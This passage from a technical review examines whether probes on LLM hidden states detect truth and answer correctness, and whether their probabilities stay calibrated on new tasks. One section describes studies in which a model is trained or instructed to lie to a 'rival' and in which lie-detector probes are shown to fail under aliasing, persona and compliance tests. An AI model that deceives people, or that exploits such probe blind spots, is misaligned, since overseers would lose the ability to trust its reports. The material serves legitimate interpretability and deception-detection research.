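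Srey and colleagues also trained probes on about 7,000 answers pooled from the seven benchmarks and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. This test changed the task, format and subject at once. The probes' ability to pick out false claims was modest and uneven, and close to chance for some subjects. They did well on average for Qwen3-8B, but for Gemma and Llama, methods that needed no training were often as good or better.

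### Labels, token positions and the remaining conflicts

The results on flexible probes conflict. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found that small neural networks transferred better than linear probes in five of six tests. They had also changed the labels. After each of the model's answers they appended the word "True" or "False", and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one, the label is

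z = c after "True", and z = 1 − c after "False".

Each answer appears with both words, so no feature of the question or answer can predict z by itself. The researchers trained these probes on TriviaQA alone and compared them with conventional probes that read the end of the answer and predict c. The table gives AUROC for the neural networks.

| Model | Test set | True/False labels | Conventional labels |
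|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.769 |
| | HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.654 |
| | PopQA | 0.653 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.752 |
| | HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.694 |
| | PopQA | 0.678 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.615 |
| | HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.607 |
| | PopQA | 0.573 | 0.585 |

For Gemma and Llama, the new probes do worse than conventional probes on TriviaQA and better elsewhere, which is the expected pattern if conventional probes rely on shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. For Qwen, the new probes already do better on TriviaQA, so their lead on HaluEval doesn't have to come from better transfer.

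A neural network probe can still use shortcuts from the answer under the new labels, although Bhandari and colleagues say the labels eliminate them by construction. Suppose that 80% of short answers are right and 80% of long ones are wrong. A probe using only the answer's length and the appended word can be right 80% of the time by predicting z = 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long one followed by "False", and z = 0 otherwise. A neural network can learn this combination from the two features, but a linear probe can't unless the language model has already combined them in its hidden state. Part of the advantage of neural networks over linear probes may therefore come from the labels, and the finding need not contradict Srey's.

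Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the probe's position along with the labels. After reading an appended "True", a model may compute something it would not compute at the end of its answer. When they applied the new probes at the end of the answer, with no word appended, the probes still worked for Gemma, were near chance for Llama and detected nothing significant for Qwen. Using the appended word with conventional labels, and predicting c from the same token, would separate the effects of the two changes.

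The choice of measure may explain another conflict. Azizian's and Moreno Cencerrado's probes transferred between factual datasets, but of the three models Kazei tested, only Llama 3.2 3B kept most of its margin over guessing. Gemma's probe lost its margin mainly through sharp drops in two transfers to PopQA. Kazei measured accuracy, which depends on a threshold as well as on how well the probe ranks answers. If a model gets most TriviaQA questions right and most PopQA questions wrong, a probe can rank PopQA answers well and still misclassify many of them with a threshold fitted to TriviaQA. AUROC depends only on ranking, so reporting it alongside accuracy would show whether the probe's direction had failed or only its threshold.

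A new dataset usually changes several things besides its subject. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tried to separate these changes using medical exam questions. According to Jafar and colleagues' summary, moving to another question collection lowered the probes' performance more than moving to another medical specialty. The collections also came from exams in different regions, so the comparison can't isolate which differences between the collections caused the drop.

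The sharpest conflict is that probes transferred broadly in Ying's and Liu's studies but narrowly in Orgad's and Azizian's. This may be because the probes judged answers from different sources. Ying's five types of statement and Liu's answers mostly came from datasets or other language models, and the model under study could have recognised many of the false ones as false. Orgad and Azizian used the model's own answers, and a model often answers wrongly because it lacks the relevant information. A direction that marks recognisable falsehoods could hold across many subjects and still miss errors caused by missing information. The narrower results matter more for the retained-calibration claim, because that claim concerns the model's confidence in its own answers.

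## Testing the probe on changed wording, complexity and instructions

Rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true, so a probe that detects truth should score both versions alike. Most tests of this use statements the model didn't write, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and probe the hidden state at the end of the statement. A correctness probe has to judge the model's own answers, and a probe that detects recognisable falsehoods can miss errors caused by missing knowledge. Success on supplied statements is therefore weak evidence that a correctness probe will work, but failure is more informative because both kinds of probe are trained on labels that may coincide with something other than truth.

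### Negated statements

SAPLMA, the neural-network classifier that Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, could tell true statements from false ones on topics absent from its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt it for LLaMA-30B and negated some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Across three late layers, accuracy fell from 81–83% to 37–41% on statements about science and from 72–77% to 43–56% on statements about companies. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have given about 50%.

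A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated science statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so its accuracy would be near 18%. The real probes' accuracy was between 18% and chance. Accuracy on negated science statements improved only a little, to 53–60%, when Levinstein and Herrmann added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set.

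Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to two directions in the hidden states. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then

h ≈ μ + τ·g + τπ·v,

where μ is an average hidden state, g is a general truth direction and v is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. Suppose the probe's weights are the average hidden state of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, which is 2(g + v). Among negated statements, the same difference is 2(g − v). The gap between the probe's scores for true and false negated statements is therefore proportional to

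(g + v)·(g − v) = ‖g‖² − ‖v‖².

The probe works on negated statements if g is longer than v, but ranks false ones above true ones if v is longer. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels v and leaves g.

The relative strength of the general truth direction and the direction that reverses under negation depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers they worked on both. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 each explained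 about a third, and in later layers the general direction explained more.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the inconsistency comes from weaker models, not from the probes. They trained simple probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low bar. They also probed each model at only one layer. For the 8-billion-parameter models they used layer 12 or 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions evenly matched, so a later layer might have given a better result.

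A probe can also fail on negated statements when the hidden states still separate true from false, but along a direction the probe has not learned. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) fitted new probes to the negated statements instead of reusing earlier probes, and found that negation did not measurably lower AUROC.

### Probes fitted without labels

Labels that coincide with something other than truth mislead a probe, so a method that needs no labels might seem safer. Burns and colleagues proposed one in 2022, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers, giving a text x⁺ that ends in "yes" and a text x⁻ that ends in "no". The probe assigns each text a probability of being true, and training minimises

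[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term requires the two probabilities to sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than truth also satisfy these requirements. If h is any property of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether it mentions a banana, a probe can set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities then sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are 0, their minimum. Which property the probe learns depends on which is most prominent in the hidden states.

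Farquhar and colleagues tested unsupervised probes on Chinchilla-70B with a set of film reviews. On unaltered prompts, the probes could tell positive reviews from negative. When the researchers appended "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, accuracy dropped to chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by the added word. Many CCS probes did too, and whether a given probe did so depended only on its random starting weights. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. A logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the hidden states still contained the information about the reviews.

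Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that CCS, Burns and colleagues' method, was only 50–57% accurate on plain statements and their negations, despite its low loss. In two of the three layers they tested, it gave affirmative statements an average probability of at least 0.96 and negated ones at most 0.04, so it was detecting "not". CCS rescales the hidden states to hide this difference, but that didn't work here. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises clusters of hidden states separately to suppress such distracting features. This substantially improved CCS on prompts with random words, but it can't guarantee that the remaining feature is knowledge.

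Another drawback of CCS for studying retained calibration is that the second term of its loss rewards probabilities near 0 or 1 whatever the evidence. A CCS probe therefore couldn't give calibrated uncertainty estimates even if it had found the right direction.

### Unfamiliar wording

Haller and colleagues tested whether the hidden states themselves depend on familiar wording. They took simple true-or-false statements and question-and-answer pairs from three benchmarks, then added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity,

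PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the model gives to each token uᵢ after the ones before it. A text that the model finds predictable has a low perplexity. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in those data.

The study covered ten models and more than 2,000 probes, each fitted and tested on the altered text. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AUROC was at least 0.96 on the original true-or-false statements and fell as average perplexity rose. This happened with linear probes, with neural networks and when the researchers asked the model whether a statement was true. Translation, however, lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity.

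The size of the decline is less certain than its existence. Haller and colleagues summarise it as a standardised slope of AUROC against perplexity, but some of their slopes are below −1, which is impossible when both variables are fully standardised. They also give two different slopes, −1.76 and −0.53, for what appears to be the same model, probe and benchmark. This makes their ranking of models uncertain, including the placement of Llama 3.1 70B as the least robust (−1.53) and Gemma-3 4B as the most robust (−0.07).

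They conclude that models store knowledge in a brittle form. But the model may have been unable to read the altered statements, since a typo in a name can remove what the fact is about. The model's own true-or-false judgements also got worse, which fits either explanation. AUROC fell even on questions the model had answered correctly in the benchmark, but those answers show only that it knew the fact under the original wording. A correctness probe should be judged against the model's accuracy on the altered questions, because a probe whose scores fall in line with the model's accuracy is working.

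### Instructions and intermediate steps

Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". On simple factual statements, the probe directions for the two versions were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers. At some layers, probes fitted to the plain statements also had much lower AUROC on the question version. Changing the final colon to a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth was decodable, so the identity of the last token didn't cause the difference.

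The instruction sometimes improved transfer. At layer 25, probes trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred weakly to factual statements without the instruction but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. This may be because the question prompts the model to prepare a yes-or-no answer, which looks similar in the hidden states whatever the subject. Probing a bare statement may therefore measure something different from probing a question about it.

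The number of steps needed to check a statement also matters. A probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the hidden states contained a usable signal. The model can verify the two-city example by checking each city, but it has to keep a count for five cities. The signal was weak for equations with three operations, and with the instruction, even a probe trained on those equations reached only 0.59.

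Longer tasks also had longer statements, and Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could judge the statements correctly when asked. If the model can't work out a sum while reading it, a probe can't decode from its hidden states whether the statement is true. A correctness probe could still succeed on that sum, because it needs only information about the sum's difficulty to predict that the model will probably get it wrong.

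### From supplied statements to the model's own answers

Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping in random facts, which produced absurdities such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced their result and then made the test harder. With Llama-2-7B, average accuracy on the original statements was 83% at the best layer. When the researchers chose false statements that were about as plausible to the model as the true ones, accuracy was 74% for probes trained on the original data and 77% for probes trained on the new data. Finally, they trained and tested probes on the model's own answers to TriviaQA questions. Accuracy was 59%, and no higher for a second model.

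The probes had trained on model-written answers, so the last drop isn't a failure of transfer. It also doesn't show that probes are generally unable to tell whether such answers are correct. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in about half of ten attempts, so the probe could gain little from a question's difficulty, and the model's knowledge is shakiest on these questions. Without this restriction, the probes in Orgad's study did well on TriviaQA.

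Bao and colleagues tested how well probes trained only on simple statements transfer to other data. On MMLU, where the answers came from the benchmark, these probes were better at ranking right options above wrong ones than probes trained on MMLU itself. They were less useful on answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote to TriviaQA questions. The probe accepted 80.3% of these answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were right, compared with 55.3% of all the answers. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Some of the modest gain in accuracy may come from question difficulty, because the test pooled answers to different questions.

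### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

A probe can pass every test on data like its training data and still have learned the wrong thing. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this with a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then someone asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer | Truth and prescribed answer |
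|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | same |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | same |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | opposite |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | opposite |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe to the ally rows. The labels are identical to those for a probe of the prescribed answer, so the two fits produce the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Holding out more ally examples can't reveal which of the two the probe detects, because every one of them comes from the first two rows. The rival rows can. There the labels are opposite, so for any fixed probe

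AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth).

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted to ally examples had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival examples, which means 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted to all four rows had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same rival examples, so the first result doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe can't be relying on the prescribed answer alone, which has the wrong value in the last two rows. It also can't be adding separate signals for the prescribed answer and the asker, because no weighted sum of the two gives the true bit in all four rows.

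The probe fitted to all four rows had about twice as many training examples, and it needed labelled examples of lying. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe fitted to both kinds of asker stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a probe could read the stated bit by layer 4. The later rise is evidence against simple copying, although no model in this version lied reliably.

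The ambiguity also arises when a model is instructed, rather than trained, to lie. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and compared a probe refitted for each instruction with one fitted once and left unchanged. For one instruction, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally examples, but on rival examples their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986.

Other labels can be confused with truth in the same way. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes on three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

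- In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds a false answer more probable than the true one.
- In the persona test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe sees "[11]" and "(13)".

Every probe failed at least one test. The likelihood result seems to conflict with Bao and colleagues' finding that wrong examples in the prompt barely affected statement probes. But they used only three wrong examples after two right ones, and no rule rewarding falsehood, so the model may still have been more likely to give the true answers. Von Klinski and colleagues also built another probe, which passed all three tests, by training it on elementary facts and answers that break instructions. This probe could still depend on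 a fourth, untested property. And because they kept only questions that the model normally answers correctly when playing itself, passing is weak evidence that the probe can detect mistakes that come from missing knowledge.

Correctness probes face the same problem in the conflict cases described earlier, where a model endorses a wrong answer or rejects a right one. To collect such cases, Lu sampled eight answers to each question about mathematics or film actors, kept one right and one wrong answer where both occurred, and then asked the model whether it believed each was correct. Let o be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let s be +1 if the model endorses the answer and −1 if it rejects it. Leaving out an interaction term that cancels, the hidden state is

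h ≈ μ + o·c + s·j,

where c is a direction for correctness and j one for the model's judgement. Subtracting the average for wrong, rejected answers from the average for right, endorsed ones gives a probe with weights 2(c + j). Its average score for wrong answers that the model endorses, minus its average for right answers that the model rejects, is

4(‖j‖² − ‖c‖²).

This has the same form as the result for negation. The stronger signal decides the conflicts, even if both are present.

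Correctness probes also tended to follow the model's judgement across subjects. Even when trained only on correctness labels from one subject, probes tested on the other ranked the endorsed wrong answers higher in all eight comparisons, two for each model. Lu then estimated the judgement and correctness directions separately, giving equal weight to endorsed and rejected answers when estimating c. The judgement direction transferred between subjects for every model, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 each time. These results cover only confident judgements on questions that drew both right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use.

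Including the conflicting cases recovered the truth in Jayabahu's game, but in Lu's study it did not produce a correctness direction that transferred. One likely reason for the difference is that the game's prompt contained everything needed to determine the bit, whereas a model that confidently endorses a wrong answer to a trivia question may not represent the right answer in its hidden states.

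## Checking whether the probe's probabilities stay calibrated

Transfer studies mostly report AUROC, which does not measure calibration and so does not directly test the retained-calibration claim. Most probes are well calibrated on data similar to their training data, but this would be true almost regardless of what they detect.

### The labels supply the calibration

At the minimum of a logistic regression's loss, called the cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the constant b is zero, which gives

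Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0.

The average predicted probability therefore equals the share of right answers in the training data. Without a penalty on the weights, the slope with respect to w is zero too:

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) hᵢ = 0.

Together, the two equations make the errors pᵢ − yᵢ uncorrelated with every activation, and so with the probe's score w·hᵢ. The probe's probabilities can't be too high on average, and its errors can't rise or fall steadily with its score. This rules out the most common forms of miscalibration, though individual bins can still be miscalibrated.

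This derivation doesn't require the hidden states to contain the model's uncertainty. A logistic regression on the question's topic meets the same conditions, and so does one on a few random numbers, which gives nearly every answer the average success rate. On new questions like the training ones, the conditions still hold approximately unless the probe has overfitted. Overfitting makes the probabilities too extreme, and a penalty on the weights pulls them back towards the average. A researcher who tunes the penalty on graded validation answers therefore uses labels to improve calibration a second time.

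Language models fine-tuned with the same loss behave similarly. Xiao and colleagues had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters predict, from the question alone, whether each of the four would answer MMLU questions correctly. The models showed almost no advantage in predicting themselves, and ECE was between 0.014 and 0.035 in all 16 combinations. The lowest ECE came from Mistral-7B predicting Qwen2.5-7B's success, so a predictor can be well calibrated about a model without access to that model's hidden states. Reducing the number of examples per training step from 16 to 1 raised one predictor's ECE from 0.025 to 0.146, although its accuracy also rose, from 79.2% to 81.0%.

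Comparing a probe's ECE with that of a model's stated confidence is uneven because only the probe has been fitted to labels. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares the two for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, both before and after using TriviaQA labels to rescale the stated confidence. The stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 before rescaling and 0.013 after, while the probe's was 0.015. After rescaling, the probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.948 against 0.825, but it had no advantage in ECE on the dataset it was trained on.

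### Correcting for a different success rate

A probe's probabilities depend on how often the model was right in the training data. Write π for that success rate and logit p for log(p / (1 − p)). By Bayes' rule, a calibrated probe's output satisfies

logit p = log [P(h | right) / P(h | wrong)] + logit π.

The first term is the evidence from the hidden state, and the second is the starting point before any evidence. If the success rate changes to π′ and the evidence term stays the same, the matching probability p′ is given by

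logit p′ = logit p + logit π′ − logit π.

Suppose a probe trained on data where 70% of answers are right assigns an answer a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. On data where only 30% are right, the starting odds are 3/7 instead of 7/3, so the correction multiplies the probe's odds by 9/49. This gives odds of 0.73 to 1, or a probability of 0.42.

The correction assumes that the hidden states of right answers and of wrong answers are each distributed as before, and that only the mix of the two has changed. This would be true if somebody removed right answers from the dataset at random, but not if the new dataset had more questions about obscure people and the probe already detected obscurity. In that case, a given hidden state still corresponds to the same chance of success, so an output of 0.80 is still right, and changing it to 0.42 would count the obscurity twice. A researcher can't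 tell which case applies from the two success rates alone. A first check is to compare the probe's average prediction on the new data with the new success rate before correcting anything.

### When rescaling can't help

The correction also fails if the probe's direction no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose that on a new task a probe gives half the answers a 0.9 probability of being correct and the other half 0.3, but the model gets 50% right in both halves. The probe's ECE is 0.30 and its AUROC is 0.5. Correcting for the base rate shifts both log-odds by the same amount, so it can't bring both predictions to 0.5.

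Platt scaling is more flexible. It fits two numbers, a and c, to graded answers from the new task:

p′ = sigmoid(a · logit p + c).

The base-rate correction is the special case where a = 1. Here the best fit is a = 0 and c = 0, which gives every answer 0.5. ECE falls from 0.30 to 0, but the probe's output still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, would produce the same result. A useless probe can therefore have excellent calibration after rescaling. Platt scaling with a positive a doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same.

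### A predictor trained on trivia

An early study showed that discrimination and calibration can hold up to different degrees on new tasks. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an output to a 52-billion-parameter base model and trained it to predict, from the question, the chance that the model would answer correctly. They fine-tuned the model and the new output together, which made the predictor more powerful than a probe on fixed hidden states. The labels came from 30 sampled answers to each TriviaQA question. They also trained a second version that added arithmetic, writing Python functions and LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

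| Test set | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained only on trivia ranked questions more accurately in arithmetic than in trivia, but its Brier score on arithmetic was more than four times that of the version trained on arithmetic. Since the ranking was good, most of the excess error probably came from badly scaled probabilities, which rescaling could have fixed. The predictor did worse on LAMBADA, where it gave low probabilities to nearly all the questions. Its Brier score of 0.431 was well above the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5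 would get, and rescaling would have helped little because the AUROC was only 0.606.

The trivia-trained predictor was mostly underconfident on new tasks. Broader training improved its calibration on GSM8K but left it overconfident. The Brier scores somewhat overstate the errors, because Kadavath and colleagues rounded each question's success rate to 0 or 1 before computing the scores. A prediction of 0.6 for a question that the model gets right 60% of the time therefore counts as an error of 0.4.

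### A probe that kept its calibration on some new questions

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* provides the best evidence that a linear probe's calibration can hold on a new dataset. Its models reason at length, then write an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. The probe reads the last token before the answer. For Qwen3-14B, the researchers fitted the probe to one answer to each of about 10,000 TriviaQA questions; 73.5% of the answers were correct. They chose the layer and penalty using only TriviaQA validation data, then tested the probe on ten answers to each of 1,000 questions from four datasets. All but TriviaQA were out of distribution, though all four consist of short factual questions.

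The rescaled column in the table shows stated confidence after isotonic regression on TriviaQA labels. The last column shows the Brier score from always predicting the dataset's success rate.

| Question set | Answers right | ECE, stated | ECE, stated and rescaled | ECE, probe | AUROC, probe | Brier, probe | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 | 0.197 |
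| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.267 | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.245 | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.075 | 0.704 | 0.076 | 0.061 |

The most striking result is on EntityQuestions, where the probe's average prediction must have been between 0.25 and 0.28, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average prediction and the success rate. The average fell by more than 40 percentage points from training, without any labels from the new dataset. The base-rate correction would have badly worsened the calibration here, turning a prediction of 0.80 into 0.34. Rescaled stated confidence also used TriviaQA labels but did not adjust in the same way.

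The probe may have adjusted because it detects how familiar the names in a question are, which accounted for much of the signal on factual questions in Ashuach's study. TriviaQA contains both famous and obscure names, so a probe trained there can learn how likely the model is to answer correctly for each. A peer probe might make the same adjustment, but the paper did not test one. It tested a logistic regression on four surface features, including the length of the reasoning and how often the model hesitated. That baseline had an ECE of 0.042 on TriviaQA and 0.340 on EntityQuestions, so those features don't explain the result.

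On SimpleQA, an ECE of 0.075 sounds good, but the model got only 6.6% of the answers right. The Brier score can be split approximately into three parts,

Brier ≈ reliability − resolution + π(1 − π),

where reliability is the average squared gap between prediction and accuracy within bins, and resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall success rate. For SimpleQA this gives 0.019 − 0.004 + 0.061 = 0.076. The probe lost more through miscalibration than it gained by separating right answers from wrong ones, so a constant did better, although choosing that constant would have required SimpleQA labels. For the second model in the study, Ministral-3-8B, the probe's Brier score on SimpleQA was 0.116, about twice the constant's 0.059.

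Some of the calibration on new data may also be luck. For Qwen, 40 combinations of layer, activation type and penalty had Brier scores within 0.005 of the best on TriviaQA validation data, so validation on the training task could hardly have distinguished these probes from the chosen one. Their worst ECEs were 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA. Changing the sampling temperature can also affect calibration. On Ministral's high-temperature answers, the average ECE was 0.100 for a probe fitted to low-temperature answers and 0.054 for one fitted to high-temperature answers.

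Calibration worsened more when the task changed more. In a repeat of the procedure with multiple-choice questions, ECE rose from 0.030 on MMLU to 0.089 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. On MATH-500, the trivia probe still had an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. The paper attributes this high ECE to the higher success rate on MATH-500, 94% compared with 73% on TriviaQA.

That explanation accounts for less than a quarter of the error. Only 5.6% of the MATH-500 answers were wrong, so overestimates can account for at most 0.056 of the ECE. The average prediction must then have been between 0.55 and 0.66, lower than on TriviaQA even though the model did better. For a calibrated probe, the average prediction on right answers is the mean of p² divided by the success rate, where p is the predicted probability. TriviaQA's figures give averages of about 0.89 for right answers and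 0.30 for wrong ones. If only the success rate had changed, the overall average on MATH-500 would have risen to 0.86, with an ECE of about 0.09. Something else about the hidden states on mathematics problems lowered the scores, so the base-rate correction alone would not have been enough. Platt scaling on graded MATH-500 answers might have been enough, since the probe still ranked the answers well.

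### Teaching the model the probe's probabilities

In the same paper, the researchers used the probe to train the model to state better-calibrated confidence, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD). They sampled reasoning and answers to TriviaQA questions, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's probability, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the edited responses. For Qwen, the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over the three new datasets, fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The same fine-tuning without the replacement only reduced it to 0.522. The probe itself averaged 0.062 in the same evaluations, so Probe-SD closed most of the gap between the model's stated confidence and the probe.

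An alternative label, the share of right answers among samples of the same question, estimated the model's success rate more accurately than the probe did, but training on it produced a worse-calibrated model, with an average ECE of 0.227. To find out why, the researchers separated the order of the labels from their values. Giving the success-share labels the probe's less extreme values halved ECE on TriviaQA, the training task, from 0.096 to 0.047, but did not reduce it on the new datasets. Keeping the probe's order with the success-share values cut average ECE on the new datasets from 0.228 to 0.145.

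That ranking mostly reflected differences between questions. Among Qwen's answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC was 0.743 on TriviaQA and between 0.56 and 0.70 on the other datasets. Replacing the probe's probability for each answer with its average probability for that question lowered the fine-tuned model's average ECE slightly further, to 0.099.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to recalibrate on graded answers from the new task. Xiao and colleagues applied a predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA. The predictor's input includes the response being scored. Its AUROC was 0.896, matching that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105. They then fitted a smooth curve from predicted to actual success rates on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 answers. ECE fell to 0.031, close to the 0.023 of the predictor trained on about 10,000 TriviaQA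 answers, and AUROC stayed the same. This works because the MMLU predictor still ranked TriviaQA answers well, and it needs far fewer labels than retraining. But the calibration comes from the new labels, so it isn't evidence that the model kept a calibrated estimate.

Recalibration can also make calibration worse. Across eight target models whose predictors were already well calibrated, Platt scaling raised ECE by 0.013 on average and isotonic regression raised it by 0.005. Platt scaling of log-odds can leave good predictions unchanged by setting a = 1 and c = 0, but Xiao's version apparently scaled the probabilities themselves, which would compress them and rule out very confident predictions. Isotonic regression can fit the noise in a small sample because its curve is flexible.

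Conformal prediction limits the share of wrong answers accepted, rather than giving each answer a probability of being right. With 99 graded wrong answers and a limit of 30%, the threshold is the 70th-lowest probe score among them, and only answers scoring above it are accepted. A new wrong answer from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 30% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a useless probe, which would also accept only about 30% of the right answers.

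Azizian and colleagues tested this on unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applied. The standard method accepted 56% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, an ordinary threshold accepted 52% and 34%, and the stricter variant accepted 24% and 9%.

Even when the guarantee holds, the chance that an accepted answer is right depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a method accepts 56% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. Then 84% of the accepted answers are right if the model gets 70% of questions right, but only 49% are if it gets 30% right. The stricter variant's rates would raise that 49% to 53%, a small gain for rejecting more than half of the right answers that the standard method accepts.

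### What a calibration study should report

The first things to check are the success rates on the training and test data, because no calibration figure can be interpreted without them. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen3 models would solve mathematics problems. They describe the probes as reasonably calibrated, based on Brier scores from 0.157 for the smallest model to 0.121 for the largest. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, a constant prediction of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09. The largest model's majority vote was right on 88% to 97% of GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, so its probe may have done no better than a constant, and the improvement with size may only reflect higher success rates. A low ECE can mislead in the same way. Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.045 on MATH-500, far lower than the probe's, because the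 model states high confidence on almost all problems and was nearly always right on MATH-500.

Researchers should report AUROC with every ECE, and ECE both before and after recalibration. If ECE is high but falls sharply after recalibration, and AUROC is good, the probe still ranks answers well but its original probabilities were miscalibrated. If AUROC is near 0.5, the fall in ECE is not evidence that the probe can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers should also report how many graded answers they used for recalibration and keep those answers out of the test set.

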